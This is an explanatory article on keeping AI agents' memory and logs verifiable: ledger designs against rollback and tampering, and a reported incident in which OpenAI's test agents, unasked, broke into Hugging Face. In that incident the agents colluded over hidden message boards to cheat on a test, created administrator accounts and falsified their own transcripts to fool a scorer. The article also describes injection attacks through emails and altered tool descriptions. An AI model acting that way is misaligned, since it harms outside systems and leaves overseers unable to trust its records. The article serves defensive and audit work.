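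The ideal agent gets the same model outputs and tool results as the real one. If the real agent reads a hostile email and saves a false account number, the ideal agent does the same, so the false number becomes part of the correct state. Continuity therefore rules out outside edits, rollbacks and forks, but not harmful entries that the agent itself writes.

The protected state includes the tool descriptions, the instructions, the transcript and any notes or files that the owner has enrolled. It leaves out ordinary working files such as logs, which other programs rewrite all the time. The check works like this:

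1. A guard program runs with the harness inside protected hardware. When a query arrives, the guard collects the current state and computes its hash.
2. It sends a fresh random number to a ledger on other machines. The ledger returns the number and hash of its latest entry, signed together with the random number.
3. If the entry number or the hash doesn't match, the guard stops the query before the model sees anything. If both match, the guard gives the agent exactly the copy it has checked.
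4. The agent plans and calls its tools. The guard then works out the next state and its hash without saving the state yet.
5. The guard sends the new hash to the ledger as entry t + 1. The ledger accepts it only if its latest entry is t. Once the guard has a signed receipt, it saves the new state.

An owner's own edit would fail this check, so the owner has to approve it separately. The approval specifies the file and its exact content before and after the change, and the guard enters the change in the ledger with the next query. Once Monday's edit was recorded, Sunday's file would no longer match.

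The ledger also limits forks. If someone starts two copies of the agent from the same saved state, both may try to write entry 8. The ledger accepts the entry from only one copy, and the other fails its next check. But the agent calls its tools before the guard writes to the ledger, so both copies could pay the same invoice before one of them stops. Jin and colleagues warn of a similar problem after a crash. If the agent has paid but the guard hasn't yet recorded the new state, repeating the query can repeat the payment. They suggest giving each request an ID that the receiving service uses to recognise repeats.

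### Ten trials against five other defences

The researchers added ElephantAgent to DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent program, and ran every attack ten times with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their rollback test is much like the invoice example. Version 1 of a project's instructions approves an outside company's code-review service. Version 2 withdraws that approval for confidential work and names an internal service instead. The attacker stops the agent, restores version 1 and asks the agent to send confidential code to the currently authorised service. The attack succeeds if the code goes to the outside company.

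In another test, the operator of a tool changes its description after the user has approved it. The new description contains hidden instructions to send internal notes to the operator.

| System | What it checks | Successful rollbacks out of 10 | Successful description changes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness alone | No added defence | 10 | 5 |
| MemLineage | Signatures on memory entries, and where each entry came from | 10 | 10 |
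| A-MemGuard | Whether the conclusions drawn from memories are consistent | 7 | 10 |
| MCP Tool Pinning | Hashes of the approved tool descriptions | 10 | 0 |
| ACE | Where information would go under the agent's plan | 10 | 0 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Tool results, keeping only the data the task needs | 10 | 8 |
| ElephantAgent | Whether the state is the latest authorised one | 0 | 0 |

MemLineage failed because every entry in the old state had a valid signature, as in the invoice example. Tool pinning stored its reference hashes with the rest of the state, so the attacker restored those as well. A-MemGuard avoided three leaks because its model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task.

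The comparison slightly favours ElephantAgent, because the other five defences check what enters the agent's context and were not built to detect rollback. The MemLineage result also comes from a third party's version of the software, since the original code was unavailable. Ten trials are few for a defence that relies on a model's judgement, because one that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all ten attacks. The small number of trials matters less for ElephantAgent's hash comparison, which always returns the same result for the same data.

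The researchers also attacked ElephantAgent itself in 14 ways, including a fake ledger, replayed messages and badly timed crashes. None of the 140 attempts succeeded, but the researchers chose the attacks and ran them on their own system.

On five coding tasks, ElephantAgent took 1.03 to 1.08 times as long as the original program, or 1.02 to 1.07 times with variation in the model's response time removed. The extra time was 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per task, mostly for hashing and saving the state. The ledger ran in the same data centre as the agent. Each check would probably take longer if an independent organisation ran the ledger elsewhere, but another second would be acceptable when processing an invoice.

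### Recovering from an entry the agent wrote itself

Jin and colleagues rely on finding harmful entries after they are made. In their test, an agent had to read an outside service's notice about a software package. An attacker had added to the notice a request that the agent include its current work in its next message. The text entered the transcript as an ordinary tool result, so the ledger recorded it like any other change. It was still in the agent's state after the attack in all ten trials.

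To recover, the user exports the recorded history, and the guard checks each record against the ledger's signed receipts. An auditor then looks for the step where the unwanted content first appeared. The guard restores the last saved state before that step, starts a new ledger and closes the old one with an entry that no state can match. Without that final entry, an attacker could bring back the poisoned state with its old ledger.

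The auditor, another model called GPT-6 Astra, found the right step in all ten attacked sessions and raised no alarm in ten clean ones. Its instructions were to look for text directing the agent to do something its owner hadn't asked for. An otherwise normal supplier email with a false account number may contain no such text, so the false number could be much harder to find.

Recovery is a deliberate rollback, so it also discards good changes made after the restored state. If the agent saved a malicious instruction on Sunday and the bookkeeper changed the merchant's account on Monday, restoring Saturday's state would remove both. She would have to re-enter the new account before the agent paid anyone.

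ElephantAgent protects only the files the owner enrols. When the researchers changed a working file outside the protected state, the check passed in all ten trials and the agent later read the malicious text. A change to an accounts file left among the agent's ordinary working files would also go undetected.

### What ElephantAgent assumes

The most important assumption for a cloud agent is that the attacker doesn't control the model. The guard makes sure that the right state goes into the request, but it can't check what happens to the request after that. If the furniture maker's provider also runs the model, it could return an instruction to pay the old account even though every continuity check passes. It would accept a request containing version 2 of the accounts file, then add hidden text or use another model to produce that instruction.

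The design also assumes that the protected hardware works. Jin and colleagues run both the guard and the ledger on Intel TDX, and the key-extraction attacks on TDX put that assumption in doubt. The user also has to be honest and approve only good content, which may be hardest after an attack. Someone who controls the storage can end the session by deleting the saved records, and the user then has to approve the local files again before a new session can start. A bookkeeper in a hurry might approve Sunday's file without noticing the account number.

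An attacker can also stop the agent by cutting it off from the ledger. The ledger needs a majority of its five copies to work, and in the tests three ran on one machine and two on another. Losing the machine with three copies would have stopped every check.

### Opal keeps a counter with the client

The outside record can be as small as one number. Opal, a memory system for personal AI, is mainly meant to stop a provider from reading a person's data or seeing which memories a query uses. Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026), in *Opal*, describe how the client, the software on the user's side, keeps a secret key and a counter that only goes up. Each request carries the next number. Afterwards, protected software on the server creates a record:

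R = (counter, root of the search index, root of the stored data, authentication code)

The roots are Merkle roots, and computing the authentication code requires the client's key. On the next request, the stored data must match the record for the current counter, so data restored from Sunday would fail this check.

The guarantee is weaker for the part of memory that Opal keeps in the server's protected working memory, such as its index of people and projects. Opal saves this part to disk only at times set by the provider's policy. After a crash, it may continue from the last saved copy. If Opal saved a copy at nine on Monday, the bookkeeper changed the account at ten and the server crashed at eleven, her change could be lost. Kaviani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open how one person's devices would share a counter.

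By design, Opal deletes old items that queries rarely use and turns recent ones into summaries that may outlast the originals. A supplier that the furniture maker pays every other year might therefore disappear from the agent's memory. A freshness check wouldn't report this, because it is normal operation. Exact bank details belong in a file that the system can't summarise or delete.

### MutMem signs each change

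*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) focuses on who changed a memory and why. The system gives each memory a weight from 0.1 to 3.0 that affects how often the agent retrieves it. The weight rises after good outcomes and falls after bad ones. A change in weight can matter as much as an edit, because an agent that rarely retrieves the merchant's new account may use a different one.

MutMem signs every change of weight and links it to the one before:

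hᵢ = H(memory ID, old weight, new weight, evidence hash, hᵢ₋₁)

The evidence hash points to a signed record of the reason for the change. The database allows each entry only one successor, which prevents two competing histories in the same database. In tests on an isolated copy, the checks detected an altered entry, a damaged signature, a changed weight and an outdated signing key.

However, an older copy of the whole database also has a valid chain. Saidi notes that a checker needs a trusted public key, the identity of the software release and saved proof material, all from outside the database. The key and the release may be the same before and after a rollback, so the checker can detect the rollback only if it saved a hash more recent than the restored copy.

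*MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026) lets a reviewer run the checks without access to the original database. A JavaScript program and a Python program gave the same verdict for the same reason in all 72 test cases. As with AIVS, the reviewer has to get the signer's key, or its fingerprint, from a separate source. No one has independently replicated the experimental findings.

The original MutMem study also shows that a signature proves little about content. Saidi planted 500 false passages, five for each of 100 questions, and MutMem stored all of them with valid signatures. A separate detector then labelled every one as probable poison, and these labels kept them out of the top five search results for all 100 questions. With the labels switched off, false passages reached the top five for 94 questions.

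Saidi tuned the detector on the same 100 questions, so it may do worse against other attacks. The detector looks for several passages in a session that share an unusual opening, so a single suspicious passage stays marked "unverified". One false account number is enough to make the invoice agent pay the wrong person.

### Is the state safer on the owner's own computer?

An owner might run the agent locally to try to avoid these problems. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The harness of each agent runs on the user's computer and saves each session there, while the model usually runs elsewhere.

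The researchers added a forged record to a saved session and then resumed the session. Each of the three programs passed the forged record to the model as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. The programs ignored records in the wrong format but didn't check where correctly formatted records came from.

Because the forger needs permission to write to the user's files, Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit. But agents often have that permission. With permission prompts turned off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. An agent that reads a hostile email might therefore leave its next session a message in which the bookkeeper appears to approve a new account.

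Deleting a false memory may not be enough either, because in the same tests the text of a deleted memory file remained in the session transcript. If a bookkeeper deletes a false account number from memory and then resumes the old session, the model could read the number again.

Two people or programs can also change a file at the same time. In scripted tests, a command from the agent overwrote someone else's recent edit in all three programs. When a real model controlled the agent, it kept the other edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file first. This result depends on the model's behavior and could change with the next model.

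Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, found a similar design weakness in OpenClaw and related agents, which run continuously on a user's computer. These agents do not check whether their memory, configuration and log files have been altered. An owner who runs an agent locally can inspect and hash these files, but has to set up the check. One simple way would be to hash the transcript at the end of a session, store the hash on another machine and compare it with a new hash of the transcript before resuming.

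### What can the owner do on a closed service?

An owner can't add ElephantAgent's guard to a closed service, but can keep an independent record of the latest authorised state. The following procedure is reasoning from the designs above, not a method that their developers tested. For the furniture maker, it would work like this:

1. The bookkeeper keeps a list of authorised changes on the firm's own computer. Each line gives the file, its hash before and after the change, the time and the person who approved it.
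2. The firm exports the memory files, instructions, tool settings and transcripts every evening, and again after each authorised change.
3. It hashes each exported file and sends the hashes to its accountant.
4. It takes the last export that passed, applies the authorised changes since then and compares the result with the new export.

For the accounts file, the comparison might look like this:

| Evening | Authorised change that day | Expected hash | Exported hash |
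|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | None | 3f8a | 3f8a |
| Monday | New account for the merchant | b61e | b61e |
| Tuesday | None | b61e | b61e |
| Wednesday | None | b61e | 3f8a |

Wednesday's hash is wrong and matches Sunday's, so the bookkeeper can tell that someone restored the old file, even if the provider's version history had also been rolled back to Sunday. A direct edit would usually produce a hash she had never seen.

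The procedure can also catch a harmful entry made by the agent, because no authorised change would explain it. This works well for an accounts file whose changes need a person's approval, but poorly for the agent's own notes, which change every day, so someone would have to read the differences. The firm should keep the notes separate from the accounts file and, if the service allows it, give the agent read-only access to the accounts file. The procedure would not catch a change that a fraudster talked the bookkeeper into approving, because that change would be on the list of authorised changes.

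The merchant's lawyer would still have to trust the firm that the files came from the provider, unless the accountant made the exports.

Daily exports can also reveal a change too late or miss it. If the provider restores the old file late on Wednesday and the agent pays early on Thursday, the owner will find the problem in Thursday evening's export, after the money has gone. If someone changes the file for two hours and then changes it back, one export at a random time of day has about an 8% chance of catching the change. Hourly exports would catch any change that lasted longer than an hour.

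ElephantAgent avoids this delay by checking before the agent acts. The owner can do something similar for payments by having the firm's own payment server compare every account number with its list. This check would stop Thursday's payment whether the old number came from a rollback, an intruder or the agent's mistake, but it wouldn't help with less specific instructions, such as "read every page of the invoice".

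### Why an export doesn't prove what the model read

An export contains what the service returned to the owner, which may differ from what the agent received. In a fork, the provider's export system could return version 2 while the harness still read version 1 from another copy. This could happen by accident if one copy updates more slowly than the other.

Even when the harness loads the right file, it may give the model only part of that file, or add instructions and encrypted reasoning that the owner can't read. A transcript that records the result of each memory read can help, but the provider's software also writes the transcript.

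An agent can also miss the latest version because its search returns an older one. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under an old risk policy. The current policy was in the company's files, but the archived one was in the same search index, and the search returned the archived one. An export would have shown the current policy in its proper place.

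ContextNest links the versions of each document in a hash chain, limits the agent to approved current versions and records which version it received. In a test of 30 questions built around outdated documents, 97% of the answers passed, compared with 90% to 93% with ordinary keyword search. However, the developers tested their own system, and the software that supplies the documents also records what the agent received.

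An owner using a closed service can get some evidence by borrowing the idea behind Opal's counter. The bookkeeper could put a random code in the accounts file, change it with every authorised update and instruct the agent to include it in each payment request. The firm's payment server would refuse requests with an old code. After Wednesday's restore, the agent would send Sunday's code and the payment would fail. A correct code would suggest that the model had seen the current file, but a dishonest provider could read the code from the file and add it to any request.

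## Why do providers keep these systems closed, and can auditors check them instead?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were impossible, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and work on cheating together. About 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated with help from another research group, Redwood Research.

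OpenAI both owned and provided these agents, while Hugging Face was an outsider trying to work out what had happened to it. OpenAI later let METR read many of its records. The case is therefore good evidence of what a provider will disclose, and what it will withhold, when it has to explain a serious incident.

### What do the reasons for secrecy rule out?

Providers have six main reasons for keeping their systems closed. Most are good reasons not to publish everything, but few rule out verification.

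Providers keep a model's weights secret because anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards, and the provider can't get the copy back. The public therefore can't rerun a closed model to reproduce its answers. A provider could still publish a hash of the weights, or the kind of proof about a secret model that Song proposes. An auditor could also test the model inside the provider's building without taking a copy away.

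After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved and closed it to researchers. METR couldn't query it, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. This makes theft less likely, but it also stops anyone from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

**Preventing imitation.** Providers encrypt or summarise a model's written reasoning because competitors can train their own models on it. OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts but restricted what it could publish. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also had METR remove part of one agent's name to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong,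 criticises OpenAI's own report for containing almost no verbatim reasoning.

The furniture maker could reply that nobody can copy a model from its reasoning about one invoice. The provider's best answer is that an imitator could pose as thousands of customers and collect enough reasoning to copy the model. A salted hash of the reasoning would suit both sides. The provider would publish the hash when the agent acts and reveal the reasoning only to a court or an auditor, who could confirm that nobody had changed it since.

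Security is one reason to keep these systems closed, because logs can contain passwords and a detailed account of a provider's defences helps the next attacker. Hugging Face used its own machines to analyse the attack it suffered, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as a benefit that no stolen credentials left those machines. But a password is harmless once its owner has changed it, and Hugging Face had begun changing its credentials within days. Security is therefore a better reason to delay publishing records than to keep them secret permanently. Apple publishes the software that runs its private AI servers and pays people who can break it, so some providers evidently think outside inspection makes them safer.

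**Other customers' privacy.** A provider's servers handle many customers' data, and the furniture maker has no right to read the others' invoices. Merkle proofs solve this problem for a log with separate entries. Privacy is harder to protect in records that mix customers together, such as the network traffic that would show a repeated payment request, because somebody has to separate each customer's data first and an outsider would have to trust whoever did it. METR mostly avoided the problem because its transcripts came from a test, not from customers' sessions.

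METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI supplied. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within its limits of time and computing power. METR estimated the times itself and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions.

Most of that went into reconstructing events afterwards. If an agent's software wrote each entry as quickly as Agent Flight Recorder did in its developers' tests, recording 17,600 actions would take less than a second. Overhead is a stronger objection to methods that can slow down every answer, such as making output repeatable.

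Providers keep these systems closed partly so they can update them freely. They change their harnesses often, and sometimes they have to act within hours. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Waiting for an auditor's approval would have been dangerous, but listing each change in a public log afterwards wouldn't have delayed anything.

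Quick repairs can destroy evidence, though. Both companies rebuilt machines that the agents had broken into. OpenAI had preserved an affected server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July, and a provider could routinely do the same before any repair.

### Who had which records?

No single organisation had a full record of the attack. The main ones were:

| Record | Who held it | What it lacked |
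|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | Times of individual actions, some stretches of activity, and the true results of some commands |
| Messages between the agents | OpenAI, on an internal server | Messages that the agents sent by other routes |
| Logs of Hugging Face's own systems | Hugging Face | Which model was responsible, and who was running it |
| The agents' logs on an outside code sandbox | A third party's system, from which Hugging Face recovered them | Actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover |

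Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. It could describe what the attacker had done to its machines, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. It later used logs from the outside sandbox to rebuild about 17,600 actions and matched them with its own logs, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

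OpenAI, by contrast, held the agents' transcripts but didn't learn until a week after the attack ended that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its technical report of August 2026 describes several earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents in the same hacking test, which were using an internal server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to that server, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet realise how significant the messages were.

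On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert about different activity led OpenAI to investigate its agents on 19 July. The next day it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

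The two companies solved the case by comparing separate records, much as the bookkeeper found the missing payment by comparing the bank's receipts with the agent's list. Hugging Face might have solved it alone, since it already had the server's name, but it could not search OpenAI's transcripts. A smaller victim with poorer logs would have depended entirely on OpenAI coming forward.

### Agents that altered their own transcripts

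The agents also found ways to falsify their transcripts, which is more worrying than the missing times. They did this because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating. They could make one command appear to run while another ran in its place. In one test, an agent's command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the result "SPOOFTEST".

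METR found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. It also looked for subtler alterations and found none, but couldn't rule them out because a successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the recording software received the false result as genuine. A log kept outside the machines the agents could control would have been more useful. The invoice agent could do similar damage if it gained control of the sandbox where its tools run. Its transcript might then show a payment to the approved account when the money had gone somewhere else, and only the bank's record would reveal the discrepancy.

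OpenAI's report is hard to reconcile with METR's on this point. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR describes altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, which it considers the real transcripts rather than the local copies that agents could edit. OpenAI's monitors may read a different log, or the two organizations may mean different things by "affecting" a log. The two reports alone don't settle the question. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

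### What METR was allowed to see

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research did the investigation. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They worked from files that OpenAI had extracted for them.

By OpenAI's own estimate, its method of selecting those files missed most of the relevant activity. On the first visit, METR started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR took a random sample of the agents' messages and searched the files for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the files covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

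OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time using a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR sampled another 100 messages:

- For 93, it found the exact action that had written the message.
- For six, it found the agent that was probably or clearly responsible, but not the action.
- For one, it found nothing.

METR concludes that the agents in its files wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the files cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The first figure is slightly overstated if it rests on the sample alone, because one miss in a sample of 100 is compatible with as many as 4.7% of messages coming from agents outside the files. The test also starts from messages, so it can't count agents that took part without writing any.

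METR learned only from the larger set of files that agents had succeeded in altering their transcripts. By then, it had already submitted two versions of its report. OpenAI chose the first files for a different purpose and later gave METR more, so this could have happened without OpenAI hiding anything. But an auditor who works from selected files needs a way to measure what the selection left out.

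Agents might have altered the message records, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thinks important changes are unlikely but couldn't rule them out. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. If a witness had been storing hashes of both sets of records since early July, METR could have checked for later changes instead of relying on what it noticed.

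### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. This excluded the agents' first use of unauthorised message boards in May and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The review also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response, which Hugging Face might have wanted to know about most.

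METR took no payment apart from the API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to describe the general terms of the arrangement. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This safeguard is clever because METR could have changed the statement if OpenAI had insisted on a damaging cut. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

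METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to invite investigators in again affected some of its decisions during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, calls the investigation an excellent precedent. A commenter on its LessWrong page argues that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another commenter points out that OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

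METR published facts that embarrassed OpenAI, including the altered transcripts, so its investigation wasn't a whitewash. But OpenAI decided whether the investigation would happen, which dates it covered and which model METR could question. An investigator with legal powers could have decided all three without OpenAI's consent.

The team also depended on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens each, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. One instance missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of files. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

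Safety filters on OpenAI's model hindered METR until OpenAI switched them off. Hugging Face had no such help in July, when commercial models' filters blocked its requests to analyze the attacker's commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. An outsider who wants to check a large agent log therefore needs a capable model that no provider can withhold.

### Public checks and appointed auditors

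An open verification procedure and an investigation like METR's have almost opposite strengths:

| | Open procedure | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Anyone can check | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays? | Whoever runs the check | METR was unpaid; OpenAI supplied the API credits |
| What can the checker read? | The published evidence, and any private data that someone hands over | Raw reasoning, messages between agents, and answers from staff |
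| Live systems or selected files? | Usually a stored record or a signed report | Files that OpenAI extracted |
| Who decides what to publish? | The checker | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Can someone else repeat it? | Yes | Only with OpenAI's permission |

METR could read the agents' private reasoning to find out why they joined the attack, which no hash or hardware report could show, but a sceptic can't repeat METR's work. The two methods would be stronger together. A provider could deposit hashes of its logs with a witness as its agents work, and an appointed auditor could later check the private files against those hashes. The public would still rely on the auditor to interpret the files, but the provider could no longer choose a convenient version of the record after an incident.

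Some outside experts owe the public less than METR does. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that can keep an expert's findings confidential under American law. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that outside advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done. Readers learn from OpenAI, rather than from CrowdStrike, that CrowdStrike helped to validate the key findings. EY's audit of Apple's private AI service is somewhat better because EY signed and published its own conclusions, although it warned most readers not to rely on them.

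METR wants a more regular process, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AI companies would log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them.

Embedded evaluators would already be inside a company when something went wrong, so they could watch live systems and ask for evidence before anyone rebuilt a machine. METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack and found that the main model had already been locked away. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

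METR's experience also suggests what to ask about these arrangements:

- Can the company dismiss an evaluator who finds something embarrassing?
- Can evaluators search the logs themselves, or only request files?
- Can they publish a finding that the company disputes?
- Will they look at agents that customers use, or only at new models and internal tests?

The last question matters most to the furniture maker. An evaluator who studies whether a new model might help hackers has little reason to look at how the provider restores backups. METR used about $400,000 in API credits, so nobody will appoint a team like that to investigate one £3,150 payment. Auditors are more useful for testing whether a provider's recording system works in general. The owner and the merchant still need a cheap way to check Thursday's entry themselves.

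### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs, and they apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates.
- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs for a suitable period of at least six months, as far as they are under its control.
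- Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses the system in its work.

None of the three articles requires evidence that an outsider can check. They don't mention hashes, signatures or witnesses, and a provider could comply with an ordinary log that its own administrators can edit. They also don't give someone like the timber merchant a right to see the logs. Article 21 of the Act lets the authorities request the logs from the provider, but a regulator would have no independent way to test whether they were accurate.

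The deployer's duty covers only what is "under its control". With a hosted agent, the furniture maker controls its exports and its payment server, but the provider controls nearly everything else, so the duty doesn't oblige the provider to hand over the harness's internal log.

The invoice agent probably isn't covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness but not paying suppliers. For agents that are covered, keeping logs for six months would be an improvement on the 30 days for which some services keep memory versions or single responses, provided that the required logs include that information.

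The EU has also postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which should put auditors in a stronger position than if they depended on a company's invitation. But outsiders would still have to trust the auditor's conclusion unless the company also had to release evidence they could check, such as dated hashes of its logs. With only one audit a year, a problem such as an agent reading an old accounts file could also go undetected for months.
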